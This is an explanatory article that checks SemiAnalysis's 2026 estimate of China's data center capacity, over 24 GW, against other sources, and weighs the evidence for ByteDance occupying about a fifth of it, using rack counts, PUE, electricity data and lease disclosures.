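# SemiAnalysis's map of China's AI data centers: what it counts, what it found and how far it can be checked

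## What did SemiAnalysis publish in September 2026?

The China Datacenter Model is a commercial database of the buildings that house China's cloud and AI computers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI infrastructure, launched it on 25 September 2026 with a newsletter article, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, by Everlyn, Dylan Patel and Patrick Schaabi. The three analysts count more than 1,000 facilities under more than 60 operators and put their combined capacity at over 24 gigawatts (GW). They estimate that ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, occupies about a fifth of that capacity and rents nearly all of its share.

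The article previews the database, which SemiAnalysis sells to companies and investors. The public therefore has the firm's totals and some of its examples, but not the list of buildings the analysts added up to get those totals.

### The firm and its customers

Patel started SemiAnalysis alone in 2020, according to his company profile, SemiAnalysis' *Dylan Patel*. In an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he said the company had a staff of 90, many of them engineers and many others former hedge fund employees. The Information reported in April 2026 that SemiAnalysis projected more than $100 million in revenue for the year.

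SemiAnalysis's newsletter has over 318,000 subscribers, according to the firm's *Careers* page. The firm also does consulting and sells what it calls institutional models, which are large datasets with forecasts. Its August 2026 catalog, *The AI buildout, quantified*, lists fourteen of these models, on subjects from memory chips to the cost of computing in orbit.

SemiAnalysis's most similar product to the China database is a global one, and its product page, *Datacenter Industry Model*, lists three groups of buyers. Hyperscalers buy the data to see what their competitors are building. These are companies that run computing on a very large scale, in China chiefly ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Makers of chips and electrical equipment want to know where their products will end up and which sites are running late. Investors use the figures to choose shares.

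In June 2026, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputed a claim that had spread from a Bloomberg article. Bloomberg had used estimates by the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open in the United States in 2026 and found only about 5 GW of it under construction. The SemiAnalysis analysts replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They dismissed rival forecasts as "vibe-coded", meaning that someone had let an AI tool collect press releases and believed the result, and they repeatedly pointed readers to their own paid model. SemiAnalysis sells data, so it gains when customers believe that the free figures are wrong. That interest explains some of the article's tone, but it is not evidence against the company's own figures.

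The same post does contain evidence that outsiders can check. For example, the developer DataOne had promised a 50-megawatt (MW) building in New Jersey within four months. A satellite image of 15 December 2025 showed workers still installing the cooling units for its second half, almost three months after an executive had called delivery imminent. SemiAnalysis's commercial motive matters much less when it publishes evidence in this much detail.

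SemiAnalysis also has ties to the stock market. Dong Jing (董静), citing Bloomberg, reported in *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini* that the firm bought Citrini Research, an investment research firm, for an undisclosed price two weeks before the China launch. That summer, SemiAnalysis had been accused of both judging the market and taking part in it. According to TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026), it wrote in early June that mass production of co-packaged optics, which puts optical links right beside a chip, would slip to 2028 or 2029. Optical stocks in Taiwan and the United States fell sharply. By the end of the month, SemiAnalysis had teamed up with the fund company Tema on an exchange-traded fund that invests in optics.

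That quarrel was about optics, but the China article also covers listed companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the landlords GDS and VNET, and readers may reasonably want to know who holds investments in them. Abram Brown's profile of Patel in The Information offers some evidence of the firm's independence. It reports that Nvidia's chief executive praised the firm on stage at Nvidia's developer conference, and that Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's next chips several days later.

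### What the model contains, and who can see it

For every facility, the China model gives the state of construction and a quarterly delivery curve through 2032, which shows how much capacity is ready or should be ready in each quarter. It also lists tenants building by building. For leading operators, Everlyn and colleagues supplement those names with allocations based on the operator's mix of customers. If analysts know that a landlord earns a certain share of its income from one customer, they can assign that customer the same share of the landlord's capacity without knowing which halls it occupies. Such an allocation may be a good estimate, but it is weaker evidence of a tenant's share of China's capacity than a name attached to a building.

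The other contents build on those two. The model splits each hyperscaler's capacity into owned and leased, and projects both forward. One tracker follows leases as companies sign them, and another follows them as landlords hand over the space. Clients also get an interactive map, along with analytics and power draw forecasts for the hubs of Eastern Data, Western Compute. Under this policy, launched in 2022, China places data centers for eastern users in designated areas, many of them inland.

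The map launched without layers for AI capacity, power and suppliers, and without an analysis of supply and demand. Everlyn and colleagues promised to add these in later updates. Without the AI layer, the 24 GW figure covers data centers of every sort, including those that serve ordinary websites and company records, so it does not measure the size of China's AI computing.

The firm presents the database as its first real look inside China and writes that its global model had until then stopped at the Chinese border. This is a slight overstatement, because the August 2026 version of the *Datacenter Industry Model* page already offered totals for China and listed it among the countries with figures for cities and major buildings. The September launch presumably added systematic coverage, with a tenant and a timeline for each site.

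Access comes at three levels. The article's opening is free and, according to its outline, covers the main findings, the industry's history and the move inland. The headline figure for ByteDance's share is also free. Paying newsletter subscribers can read the chapters on individual tenants, which cover the AI strategies and the leased and owned sites of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The database, which gives clients the buildings behind ByteDance's share, is a separate product, and the article refers readers to the sales department for it. The global version of the database comes as an Excel workbook with a dashboard, a year of quarterly updates and calls with the analysts, and is not included in a newsletter subscription.

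The number of operators has also grown. Six weeks after the launch, *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 70 operators, about ten more than before, while the number of facilities was still "over 1,000". The new operators may be small, but adding that many in six weeks means the database was probably incomplete at launch, so "over 24 GW" is best read as a minimum.

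### What a megawatt means here

SemiAnalysis measures data centers by critical IT power, the electrical power that a building can supply to its computers, excluding cooling and losses. In the China article, Everlyn and colleagues refer simply to capacity, but they write that they built the China model to the same standard as the global one, which counts critical IT power.

A building with 100 MW for computing equipment could run about 166 of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 systems, or some 64,000 AI chips, if it held nothing else. The CloudMatrix384, one of the larger machines that could go inside, has 384 chips and draws nearly 600 kilowatts, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*.

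The building as a whole needs more than 100 MW, because the heat has to go somewhere and every transformer and battery wastes a little. Engineers express the overhead as power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the power the whole facility draws divided by the power its computers draw. At a PUE of 1.3 and with every computer at full load, the sum is

100 MW × 1.3 = 130 MW from the grid.

A site that draws 130 MW constantly for a year uses about 1.14 terawatt-hours of electricity. Its developer can advertise it as 130 MW while SemiAnalysis enters it as 100 MW, and both can be right, so it is easy to make mistakes when comparing published totals.

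### Who owns it and who uses it

The company that owns a data center building often doesn't own the computers inside it. When a hyperscaler builds and owns a data center for its own use, the industry calls this self-build. Bianews' *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), a Chinese trade-press summary of the findings, reports that Huawei relies almost entirely on self-build in China, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu use both their own buildings and rented ones.

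In the colocation business, a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own computers. Retail colocation means renting racks to many small customers, and wholesale colocation means renting whole halls or buildings to one large customer. VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, is a large colocation site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* page estimates its IT power at 221 MW, from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment, and describes the chips inside as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". Tenants are hard to identify this way because satellite images can show the cooling equipment but not who is renting the space.

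A landlord can also build to the design of a tenant who has already committed, which is called build-to-suit. Tan and colleagues visited one such project, the Galaxy campus, also in Ulanqab. The energy company Envision plans up to 800 MW of IT capacity there, in four phases, for two internet companies.

### From announcement to running computers

Suppose a developer holds a press conference about the 100 MW building. The building is now an announced project, which has no firm delivery date and may never be built. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the American example of Data City, a 5 GW campus whose developer promised the first 300 MW for 2026. They found no news after the announcement and no sign of work on satellite images.

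A building enters what SemiAnalysis calls the dated pipeline once it has an expected delivery date. In its American work, the firm looks for control of the site, equipment on order, a signed grid connection agreement or walls going up. The 24 GW in the China article excludes about 20 GW of dated pipeline and about another 30 GW of announced projects. Bianews described the 20 GW as projects "under construction", which is a stronger claim because a project can have a delivery date before construction starts.

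Delivered capacity is finished and handed over. Large sites reach this stage one part at a time. Envision delivered the first 120 MW of Galaxy in August 2026 and expects to complete the campus by the end of 2027, so most of the campus's 800 MW was still in the pipeline in the autumn of 2026.

The vacancy rate is the share of delivered capacity that nobody has leased. Customers can also lease capacity before it is delivered. Galaxy had customers for all four phases before most of it was built, so the model needs separate trackers for leases signed and leases delivered. Adding the two together would count the same megawatts twice.

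The computers come last. A tenant who has leased all 100 MW may have installed machines that draw only 40 MW, perhaps because the chips are late. At the same PUE, the building then takes about 52 MW from the grid, although the landlord has no capacity left to lease. Utilization is a separate measure, the share of installed capacity in use, and a fully leased hall can have low utilization.

For its global model, SemiAnalysis tracks each site through a similar sequence, using different evidence at each step. The analysts start with property records and permits, then look at satellite images of earthworks and steel. They estimate the designed capacity from rooflines, generator yards and cooling plants. They use utility filings and freedom-of-information requests to find out when the power arrives, and estimates of chip shipments to help establish whether the computers have arrived. Some of these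 methods are hard to apply in China, because American county records and the US Freedom of Information Act do not cover places like Ulanqab. For China, Everlyn and colleagues refer to primary sources that are mostly in Chinese, and Tan and colleagues describe their September trip as part of continuing fieldwork for the model.

### The two assumptions

Everlyn and colleagues present the database as a test of two beliefs they call lazy: that China is big and that China is empty. They blame both on a lack of information. ByteDance, the largest tenant, is private and files no annual report with the US securities regulator. Several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares, and few analysts abroad read the Chinese sources. They write that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

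SemiAnalysis's own account contradicts neither belief. The analysts put a number on the size of China's data center sector, which by their count is larger than those of Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. They concede that vacancy rates are high and that developers compete hard on price, but they object that AI data centers have still filled quickly. That claim covers only one part of the market, so it is compatible with a high national vacancy rate.

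## How large is China's data center fleet, and why do estimates differ?

Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 GW of finished data centers in China. The total would reach about 44 GW if developers also built the planned projects that have dates, and 74 GW if they built the announced projects too. Other published figures for the finished fleet run from about 5 GW to 34 GW, and one research firm expects 40 GW by the end of 2026. These figures do not all cover the same buildings, and some are probably for power measured at the computers, while others are for power measured at the grid connection.

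Everlyn and colleagues put capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 GW in the United States, about 15 GW in the rest of Asia-Pacific, about 14 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, and about 2 GW in Latin America. Adding China brings the total to 111 GW, of which the United States has half and China a little over a fifth. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) shows 40 campuses that should open in 2027 and together hold more than 24 GW, as much as the whole Chinese fleet.

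The article gives no date for China's 24 GW, while the American figure is for the end of 2026, three months after the article came out. Everlyn and colleagues leave the dated pipeline out of the 24 GW, which suggests that they counted only buildings finished by September. If so, the comparison slightly understates China's capacity, because more halls will open there before the end of the year.

Bianews and ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) both described the 20 GW of dated pipeline as work already in progress. The two readings are probably not independent, since ServerNews cites the trade outlet Datacenter Dynamics and Bianews mentions that outlet's request to ByteDance for comment.

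The 30 GW figure for announced projects is also hard to interpret. In November, Tan and colleagues reported 25 GW of announced projects in Inner Mongolia alone. That is five-sixths of the national total if they used "announced" as the September article does, or half of a 50 GW total if they also counted projects with delivery dates.

### Counting buildings in China

Satellites can photograph Inner Mongolia as easily as Texas. But SemiAnalysis's global model also relies on American paperwork, and an analyst studying China needs Chinese substitutes for it, some of which exist.

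One source is the project filing. Guangdong province approves and supervises investment projects through an online system, and Blackridge Research's *China's Data Center Industry* summarizes an entry for the second phase of a data center by a company in Shaoguan. The entry lists a floor area of 88,394 square meters, the number of racks, a power of 14 kilowatts (kW) per rack, a start date of June 2026 and a completion date of December 2028. An analyst can multiply the number of racks by the kilowatts per rack to get the IT power, and use the completion date to place the building in the pipeline of future capacity.

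The summary also contains an error that could easily end up in a database. It gives 123.4 racks and a total of 1.728 MW, which would leave each rack with over 700 square meters of floor. Somebody probably lost a factor of 100. With 12,340 racks, the sum is

12,340 racks × 14 kW = 172.8 MW

and each rack has about 7 square meters, which is far more plausible for a building with corridors and cooling rooms. Chinese documents often count in units of ten thousand, so a decimal point can slip in translation. This one slip would take 171 MW out of the national count, or 0.7% of 24 GW.

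Tender documents are another substitute. According to Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers*, Bloomberg used tenders and filings to identify 36 planned data centers in China's western deserts, with more than 115,000 Nvidia chips between them. Such documents record what a company intends to build or buy. Analysts can check what it did build by using satellite images to estimate power from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI did this for VNET's Bayin campus, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) did it for a Huawei site.

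It is harder to establish when a data center gets power, and SemiAnalysis has not said publicly what it uses in China instead of American utility filings.

Analysts can miscount data centers even with good documents. Large campuses open in phases, so an analyst who counted the whole Galaxy campus as finished when Envision had delivered only the first phase would have overstated it almost sevenfold. The same hall can also appear in several records under different names. The landlord lists it among its properties, the tenant may list it as part of its cloud, and the permit names a local subsidiary. The Shaoguan builder's name, for instance, contains "Wanguo", the Chinese name of the landlord GDS, and an analyst who missed that could count the campus twice.

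Small sites cause the opposite error, an undercount. The facilities SemiAnalysis counts average about 24 MW. A half-megawatt server room in the basement of a bank or hospital can't be seen from above, and its owner may never publish a tender for it. Ten thousand such rooms would add 5 GW.

Outsiders have little evidence of how well SemiAnalysis handles these problems in China, because its model there is too new to have a track record like the one it has in North America. In an earlier article on AI's energy needs, SemiAnalysis still took its totals for China and other regions outside North America from another firm, Structure Research, and added only individual sites of its own. For North America, SemiAnalysis writes that its staff review every site dozens of times a year, and that over six months its forecast for the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for hyperscalers' own buildings and by less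 than 5% for colocation. A stable forecast can still be wrong, but large errors in the site data would probably have forced bigger revisions.

### What other people count

Rystad Energy, a Norwegian research company, gives a higher figure. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts the installed fleet at 32 GW at the end of 2025 and forecasts 40 GW at the end of 2026, then only another 20 GW by 2030. The forecast is based on announced projects, so its growth probably slows because few developers have announced anything for 2029 yet.

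Two other estimates are consistent with Rystad's. Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) expected capacity to grow 30% in 2025, to 30 GW, which implies about 23 GW a year earlier. A text reposted as *Increase in global electricity demand by sector, 2024-2030*, apparently from the International Energy Agency (IEA), projects that China's capacity will grow by around 180% to almost 70 GW in 2030, which implies about 25 GW in 2024. If all these figures measured the same thing, SemiAnalysis's count for late 2026 would roughly match the other estimates for 2024.

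The Chinese government counts racks. China had more than 13.73 million standard racks in operation at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration's annual report, which Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarizes. A standard rack is an accounting unit of 2.5 kW, so a physical rack of 14 kW counts as 5.6 standard racks. The conversion is

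13.73 million racks × 2.5 kW = 34.3 GW.

A rack's rating normally describes the equipment inside it, so the official total should be IT power, which is also what SemiAnalysis measures. If so, the official total is 10 GW higher than SemiAnalysis's, although it is at least nine months older.

The government's count probably includes many sites that SemiAnalysis leaves out, such as the server rooms of public bodies and companies. It could also be too high, because operators report the racks and local governments like to show progress on computing infrastructure. According to the same official report, a state platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, close to the number in SemiAnalysis's database. The similarity is weak support for either total, because the published summary omits the share of racks those facilities hold.

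At the low end, Baxtel's *China Data Center Market* lists 303 facilities with 5,363 MW, including Hong Kong. Baxtel is a commercial directory, useful mainly to customers looking for space. It lists only 23 facilities for China Telecom. By SemiAnalysis's count, the state carriers own a third of national capacity, or about 8 GW, which is more than Baxtel's total for the whole country.

### Where could a factor of 15 come from?

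Everlyn and colleagues do not name the estimates behind their 15-fold spread. The 40 GW that Rystad expects for the end of 2026 is more than seven times Baxtel's 5.4 GW. For a 15-fold spread, Rystad's figure would have to be compared with one below 2.7 GW, or Baxtel's with one above 80 GW.

A property consultancy could plausibly arrive at a figure below 2.7 GW, because consultancies typically count only rental space in a few big cities and leave out buildings that hyperscalers and state carriers keep for themselves. A reader who took such a figure for a national total would wrongly conclude that China's fleet is tiny.

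Including planned projects can raise the top of the range. SemiAnalysis's finished, dated and announced capacity adds up to 74 GW, almost 14 times Baxtel's figure. The factor of 15 is therefore believable as the spread between figures in circulation, but it is poor evidence that experts disagree that much about the finished fleet. Among sources that try to cover the whole country, the highest recent figure is less than twice the lowest.

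### How much of the gap with Rystad is cooling?

SemiAnalysis counts the power available to computers. If Rystad counts the power that whole buildings can draw, its figure should be higher by the PUE. The National Data Administration reports an average PUE of 1.34 for ultra-large facilities at the end of 2025. Applied to SemiAnalysis's total, this gives

24 GW × 1.34 = 32 GW at the meter,

the same as Rystad's figure for the end of 2025.

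The match is misleading because the two numbers are for different dates. Rystad expects 8 GW of growth during 2026, so if growth is steady, its estimate for late September would be about 38 GW. A PUE of 1.58 would be needed to get from 24 GW to 38 GW, and China's average is lower. That average fell from 1.54 to 1.48 in the final year of an efficiency plan the government launched in 2021, according to *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025).

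The figure of 1.34 is probably too low for the whole fleet, since it covers only the largest and most efficient sites. Multiplying SemiAnalysis's 24 GW by 1.48 instead gives 35.5 GW. Cooling and electrical losses could therefore explain about 60% to 80% of the 14 GW gap, leaving 2 to 6 GW that small server rooms could easily account for. If the 24 GW is a forecast for the end of the year, that remainder grows by about 2 GW.

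SemiAnalysis's numbers are also lower than the IEA's outside China, which suggests that the two use different definitions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe 50 GW as essentially the entire global market up to 2024. What appears to be the IEA's text gives 97 GW for that year, or about 72 GW without China. If SemiAnalysis's 50 GW also leaves out China, the IEA figure is 1.44 times as large. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, computers, storage and networking use about 70% of the electricity in a modern data center, which corresponds to a PUE of 1.43. The two ratios would be similar if SemiAnalysis counted only the power used by computing equipment and the IEA counted the whole building's, but the 50 GW is a loose remark, so such a close match is partly luck.

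This explanation assumes that Rystad's figure covers the power used by whole buildings, which Selvaraju and colleagues do not state. If it covers only IT power, PUE explains none of the gap, and the two firms disagree by 14 GW about the same quantity. The official rack count is similarly ambiguous. Its 34 GW appears to confirm Rystad's 32 GW, but if the racks represent IT power, the buildings around them could draw 46 GW even at a PUE of 1.34, and Rystad's estimate would be well below the government's.

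Rystad could resolve most of this uncertainty by stating whether its gigawatts measure IT power, total building power or the size of the grid connection. SemiAnalysis would need to date its 24 GW figure, state the minimum site size it includes and publish a total for each type of operator. The National Data Administration could help most by breaking down its rack count by facility size and explaining how operators convert physical racks into standard ones. None of the three would have to reveal addresses or tenants.

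### What the electricity figures allow

Electricity use provides another check, because a data center cannot use more power than its connection and equipment allow. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

Selvaraju and colleagues expect Chinese data centers to use 289 TWh in 2030, more than double the 2025 level. Consumption in 2025 was therefore below 145 TWh, an average load of at most 16.5 GW, or about half of Rystad's 32 GW. The firm's growth rate of 19% a year gives a closer figure:

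289 TWh ÷ 1.19⁵ = 121 TWh, or 13.8 GW on average.

That is 43% of capacity and is consistent with Rystad's statement that data centers used 1.2% of China's electricity in 2025, when the country's total use was just over 10,000 TWh.

Data centers can have an average load of 43% with less than 57% of their space empty, because computers rarely all run at full power and operators keep some capacity in reserve. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that data centers fill up gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need. The IEA estimated that data centers worldwide used 415 TWh in 2024, an average of 47 GW. That is 49% of the 97 GW of capacity given in the reposted text, so Rystad's ratio for China is slightly below the world's.

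Rystad's 32 GW is more likely to be total building power than IT power. If it were IT power, the buildings could draw about 47 GW at a PUE of 1.48, and their average load would be only 29% of that. A load that low would be unusual, though China's data centers may be that idle.

Other estimates of electricity use vary more than Rystad's numbers suggest. In 2025, the IEA projected that China's data center consumption would rise by 175 TWh, or 170%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies about 103 TWh in 2024. Its April 2026 update kept the global outlook close to the earlier projection and raised the world total to 485 TWh for 2025. If China still accounted for a quarter of that total, the share Ye reports for 2024, it used about 121 TWh in 2025, the same as Rystad's implied figure.

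The academic inventory *From Gigabytes to Gigatons* (Jin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Chinese data centers' electricity consumption grew from 5.4 TWh in 2006 to 157.4 TWh in 2023, about 50% more than the IEA's figure for 2024. It mapped the data centers and linked them to a model of the electricity network. Caixin Global's *How to Balance Deployment of Power-Hungry Data Centers* (2025) gives 140 TWh for 2024. *China's AI boom to drive data centre power demand to 774 TWh*, from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, does not state current use, but it forecasts that consumption will quadruple to 774 TWh by 2030, which implies a starting point of around 190 TWh.

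| Source | Period | Electricity use | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 2023 | 157 TWh | 18 GW |
| IEA (implied) | 2024 | 103 TWh | 12 GW |
| Caixin Global | 2024 | 140 TWh | 16 GW |
| Selvaraju and colleagues (implied) | 2025 | 121 TWh | 14 GW |
| Wood Mackenzie (implied) | starting point of forecast | about 190 TWh | 22 GW |

Official figures also conflict. Ye cites a report on the State Council's website that put data centers' electricity consumption at 200 TWh in 2020, and a later government figure of 77 TWh for 2022. Consumption did not fall by 60% during two years of rapid building, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two cover different things.

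Goldman Sachs's figures have a similar problem. Ye, citing Bloomberg, reports that the bank put consumption at 200 TWh in early 2025, an average load of 23 GW. The bank's capacity figures also imply 23 GW at the end of 2024, which would mean every data center in China was running at full capacity all the time. The figures can be reconciled if the capacity covers only IT power, since the buildings could then draw about 34 GW in total.

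The National Energy Administration publishes more regular figures for a category called internet data services. *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (Zheng Xin, 2026) reports that this category used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier. An official of the China Electricity Council told the newspaper that this was close to the total for all of 2024. The category therefore used roughly 50 TWh in 2024, half of the IEA's estimate for all data centers. It presumably leaves out many sites owned by companies in other industries, such as telecom companies and banks.

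This official series rules out the smallest estimates of the fleet. The category drew an average of 11.4 GW in the first half of 2026. Baxtel's 5.4 GW of data centers could draw only about 8 GW at a PUE of 1.48, even with every computer at full load. SemiAnalysis's fleet could draw 32 to 36 GW and Rystad's about the same or more, so both are large enough to account for every estimate in the table. Electricity data cannot be used to choose between them without knowing how heavily the computers run.

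The official growth rate of 44% is also a reason to think the 121 TWh figure will soon be out of date. If internet data services still made up half of the total in 2026, as they roughly did in 2024, all data centers would be using about 200 TWh a year. That is probably too high, because the category probably includes the specialist landlords whose AI halls are growing fastest, which would have raised its share. Still, 44% is more than twice the yearly growth that Rystad forecasts for the rest of the decade.

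Forecasts for 2030 differ more than estimates of current use. The IEA's projection comes to about 278 TWh, close to Rystad's 289 TWh. Caixin Global gives 400 TWh and equates this with 6% of national consumption. Those figures cannot both be right, because they imply that China will use less than 7,000 TWh in total. It already used over 9,500 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, and the agency expects consumption to grow by another 2,600 TWh by 2030.

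DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast faces* (2026) predicts that the United States will keep a substantial lead over China in capacity. The 118 GW forecast for the United States in 2030 is about twice the 60 GW that Rystad projects for China. In SemiAnalysis's figures for 2026, US capacity is 2.3 times China's.

Wood Mackenzie's 774 TWh corresponds to an average load of 88 GW, which would need a far larger Chinese fleet than Rystad's. If developers finished every project on SemiAnalysis's lists by 2030, including the 30 GW with no delivery date, China would have 74 GW of IT power, and at a PUE of 1.34 the buildings could draw 99 GW. To reach Wood Mackenzie's figure, they would have to average almost 90% of that maximum, about twice the percentage that Rystad's figures imply for 2025.

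## Does ByteDance occupy a fifth of the country's capacity?

Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies "roughly a fifth" of the delivered data center capacity in China and rents nearly all of it. A fifth of 24 GW is 4.8 GW, and if "roughly" means 17.5% to 22.5%, the range is 4.2 to 5.4 GW. Public evidence accounts for about 0.9 GW with fair confidence, or about 1.7 GW if orders and approved projects are included. None of this evidence contradicts SemiAnalysis's estimate, but most of the 4.8 GW rests on data that only SemiAnalysis's customers can see.

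ByteDance's share depends on the national total. Its 4.8 GW would be 14% of the 34 GW in the official rack count. This assumes that the extra 10 GW consists of places like hospital server rooms, where ByteDance rents nothing. If SemiAnalysis has missed some large rented campuses, ByteDance may rent space in those too, and its share might hardly change. Rystad's total is riskier to use because it may measure the power of whole buildings. If so, ByteDance's 4.8 GW would also have to be converted to whole-building power, which would bring its share back to nearly a fifth.

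Like the national total, the estimate covers more than AI. ByteDance's servers in China deliver videos for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and run the cloud business Volcano Engine and the chatbot Doubao. ByteDance's share of the country's AI computing could therefore be well above or below a fifth. The estimate also leaves out the capacity ByteDance rents abroad.

ByteDance may not be using all of this space. VNET's wholesale customers had committed to 970 MW of the capacity it had in service at the end of June 2026 but were using only 744 MW, according to Pulse 2.0's *VNET*. If "occupies" means "leases" and ByteDance uses the same share of its capacity as those customers, it is using about 3.7 GW of its 4.8 GW.

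### Finding a tenant that nobody names

ByteDance is private, so it doesn't have to report its lease commitments as a listed company would, and its landlords rarely disclose which capacity it leases. In August 2026, VNET told investors about a 345 MW order in the Beijing area but described the customer only as a leading cloud service provider, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *VNET Group, Inc. (VNET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

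Bianews reports no answer from ByteDance to Datacenter Dynamics' request for comment, and neither Bianews nor ServerNews gives a rival estimate of its share.

An analyst can still identify tenants indirectly, and the landlord Chindata is a good example. HEC Tech, an industrial company that was buying into Chindata's Chinese business, had to answer questions from the stock exchange about the purchase. HEC Tech's reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025) put Chindata's running capacity at 782 MW of IT power at the end of May 2025. It also listed the largest customers by revenue, without names. "Customer 1" paid 4.85 billion yuan of Chindata's 6.05 billion yuan in revenue in 2024, and about 84% of revenue in the first five months of 2025. If its share of the capacity matches its share of the revenue, the sum is

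782 MW × 80% to 84% = about 630 to 650 MW.

Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026) describes Chindata as a core provider of computing infrastructure for ByteDance, so the large unnamed customer is probably ByteDance.

A huge customer probably pays less per megawatt, so its share of revenue would slightly understate its share of capacity. If Customer 1 paid 10% less per megawatt than everyone else, its 2024 share of revenue would correspond to 640 MW instead of 627 MW. The error would be far larger if Customer 1 were not ByteDance, because the whole 630 MW would then belong to another company.

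The method works less well for other landlords. HEC Tech compared Chindata with two listed competitors, Runze and Data Port, whose five largest customers brought in 91% and 98% of revenue in 2024. Such figures show that a landlord depends on a few large customers, but they don't identify them. State carriers are among the main customers of Chinese data center companies. If a carrier rents a hall and sublets it to ByteDance, the landlord's accounts show only the carrier.

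For buildings that ByteDance owns, analysts can look at local government approvals, requests to suppliers and the company register. These usually name ByteDance or a subsidiary, so they identify the occupant with more certainty than a landlord's accounts do. But an approval shows what a company is allowed to build, and a new subsidiary shows only that it has plans of some kind in a city.

### The public evidence, deal by deal

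ByteDance is a customer at Chindata's campus near Datong, in the northern province of Shanxi, according to Bianews. Datong accounts for 41% of the book value of Chindata's buildings. If it has the same share of Chindata's capacity, the campus has about 320 MW. Those 320 MW are part of Chindata's 782 MW, so adding them to the 630 to 650 MW would count the same halls twice.

ByteDance also has a campus of its own in Datong. Chen, in *ByteDance to invest US$614 million in computing centre in China*, found the approval for its second phase on the provincial government's website. The document provides for six two-story data center buildings with 15,604 server cabinets of 12 kW each:

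15,604 cabinets × 12 kW = 187 MW.

Data Center Dynamics' *ByteDance to develop 614m AI data center in Shanxi province China* gives 12,604 cabinets, which would make 151 MW. It credits the story to Chen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, so the lower number is probably a typing error. Builders started on the first phase's four buildings in May 2023 and had nearly finished when the second phase won approval. If each is as large as a building in the second phase, the first phase adds about 125 MW.

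The two Datong campuses are easy to confuse. Both have "Taihang" in their names, after the nearby mountains, and the directory Baxtel lists a Chindata base in the area about 17 miles from ByteDance's site. An analyst who treated them as one campus would get both the owner and the size wrong.

The largest reported lease is with VNET. Cao and Cai (2026), in *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance*, reported on 5 March that ByteDance had ordered about 500 MW in China. Their sources were anonymous, and neither company responded. VNET's own figures support the story. According to iTiger's *VNET Group Reports Strong Q2 2026 Earnings with Marked Profitability Gains*, VNET had won 862 MW of large orders since the start of the year, including the 345 MW order in the second quarter. The 517 MW from earlier orders is close to the size Cao and Cai reported, although it could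 have come from several customers.

Most of the 500 MW can't have been part of ByteDance's delivered capacity by the summer. Between the end of March and the end of June, VNET's committed capacity in service grew by only 101 MW across all customers. VNET had another 585 MW under construction.

VNET's Bayin campus in Ulanqab is separate evidence, because its 221 MW were already running in December 2025. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027, an increase of 479 MW, but names ByteDance only as a possible user. Most of the 500 MW order could be going there, but Cao and Cai do not name a site, and the similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence.

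In September 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance was talking to data center companies about adding 5 to 6 GW in Ulanqab, according to Bianews. This would more than double the capacity SemiAnalysis attributes to ByteDance in all of China. Talks are weaker evidence than even an announced project, so none of the proposed capacity belongs in the present total.

| Evidence | Date | Place | IT power | Stage |
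|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chindata's Customer 1, probably ByteDance | May 2025 | several sites, including Datong | 630–650 MW | delivered |
| VNET's Bayin campus, possibly ByteDance | December 2025 | Ulanqab | 221 MW | delivered |
| ByteDance's own campus, first phase | begun May 2023 | Datong | about 125 MW, if buildings match | nearly finished at last report |
| ByteDance's own campus, second phase | approved after the first phase began | Datong | 187 MW | approved |
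| Reported VNET order | March 2026 | China, site not named | about 500 MW | mostly undelivered in June 2026 |
| Reported talks | September 2026 | Ulanqab | 5,000–6,000 MW | no contract reported |

Chindata and Bayin together account for about 860 MW that is finished and probably ByteDance's, or 18% of 4.8 GW. Adding both phases of the Datong campus and the whole VNET order brings the total to about 1.7 GW, or 35%. Counting only items with both a documented capacity and a named ByteDance subsidiary leaves just the second phase in Datong, which is 4% of 4.8 GW.

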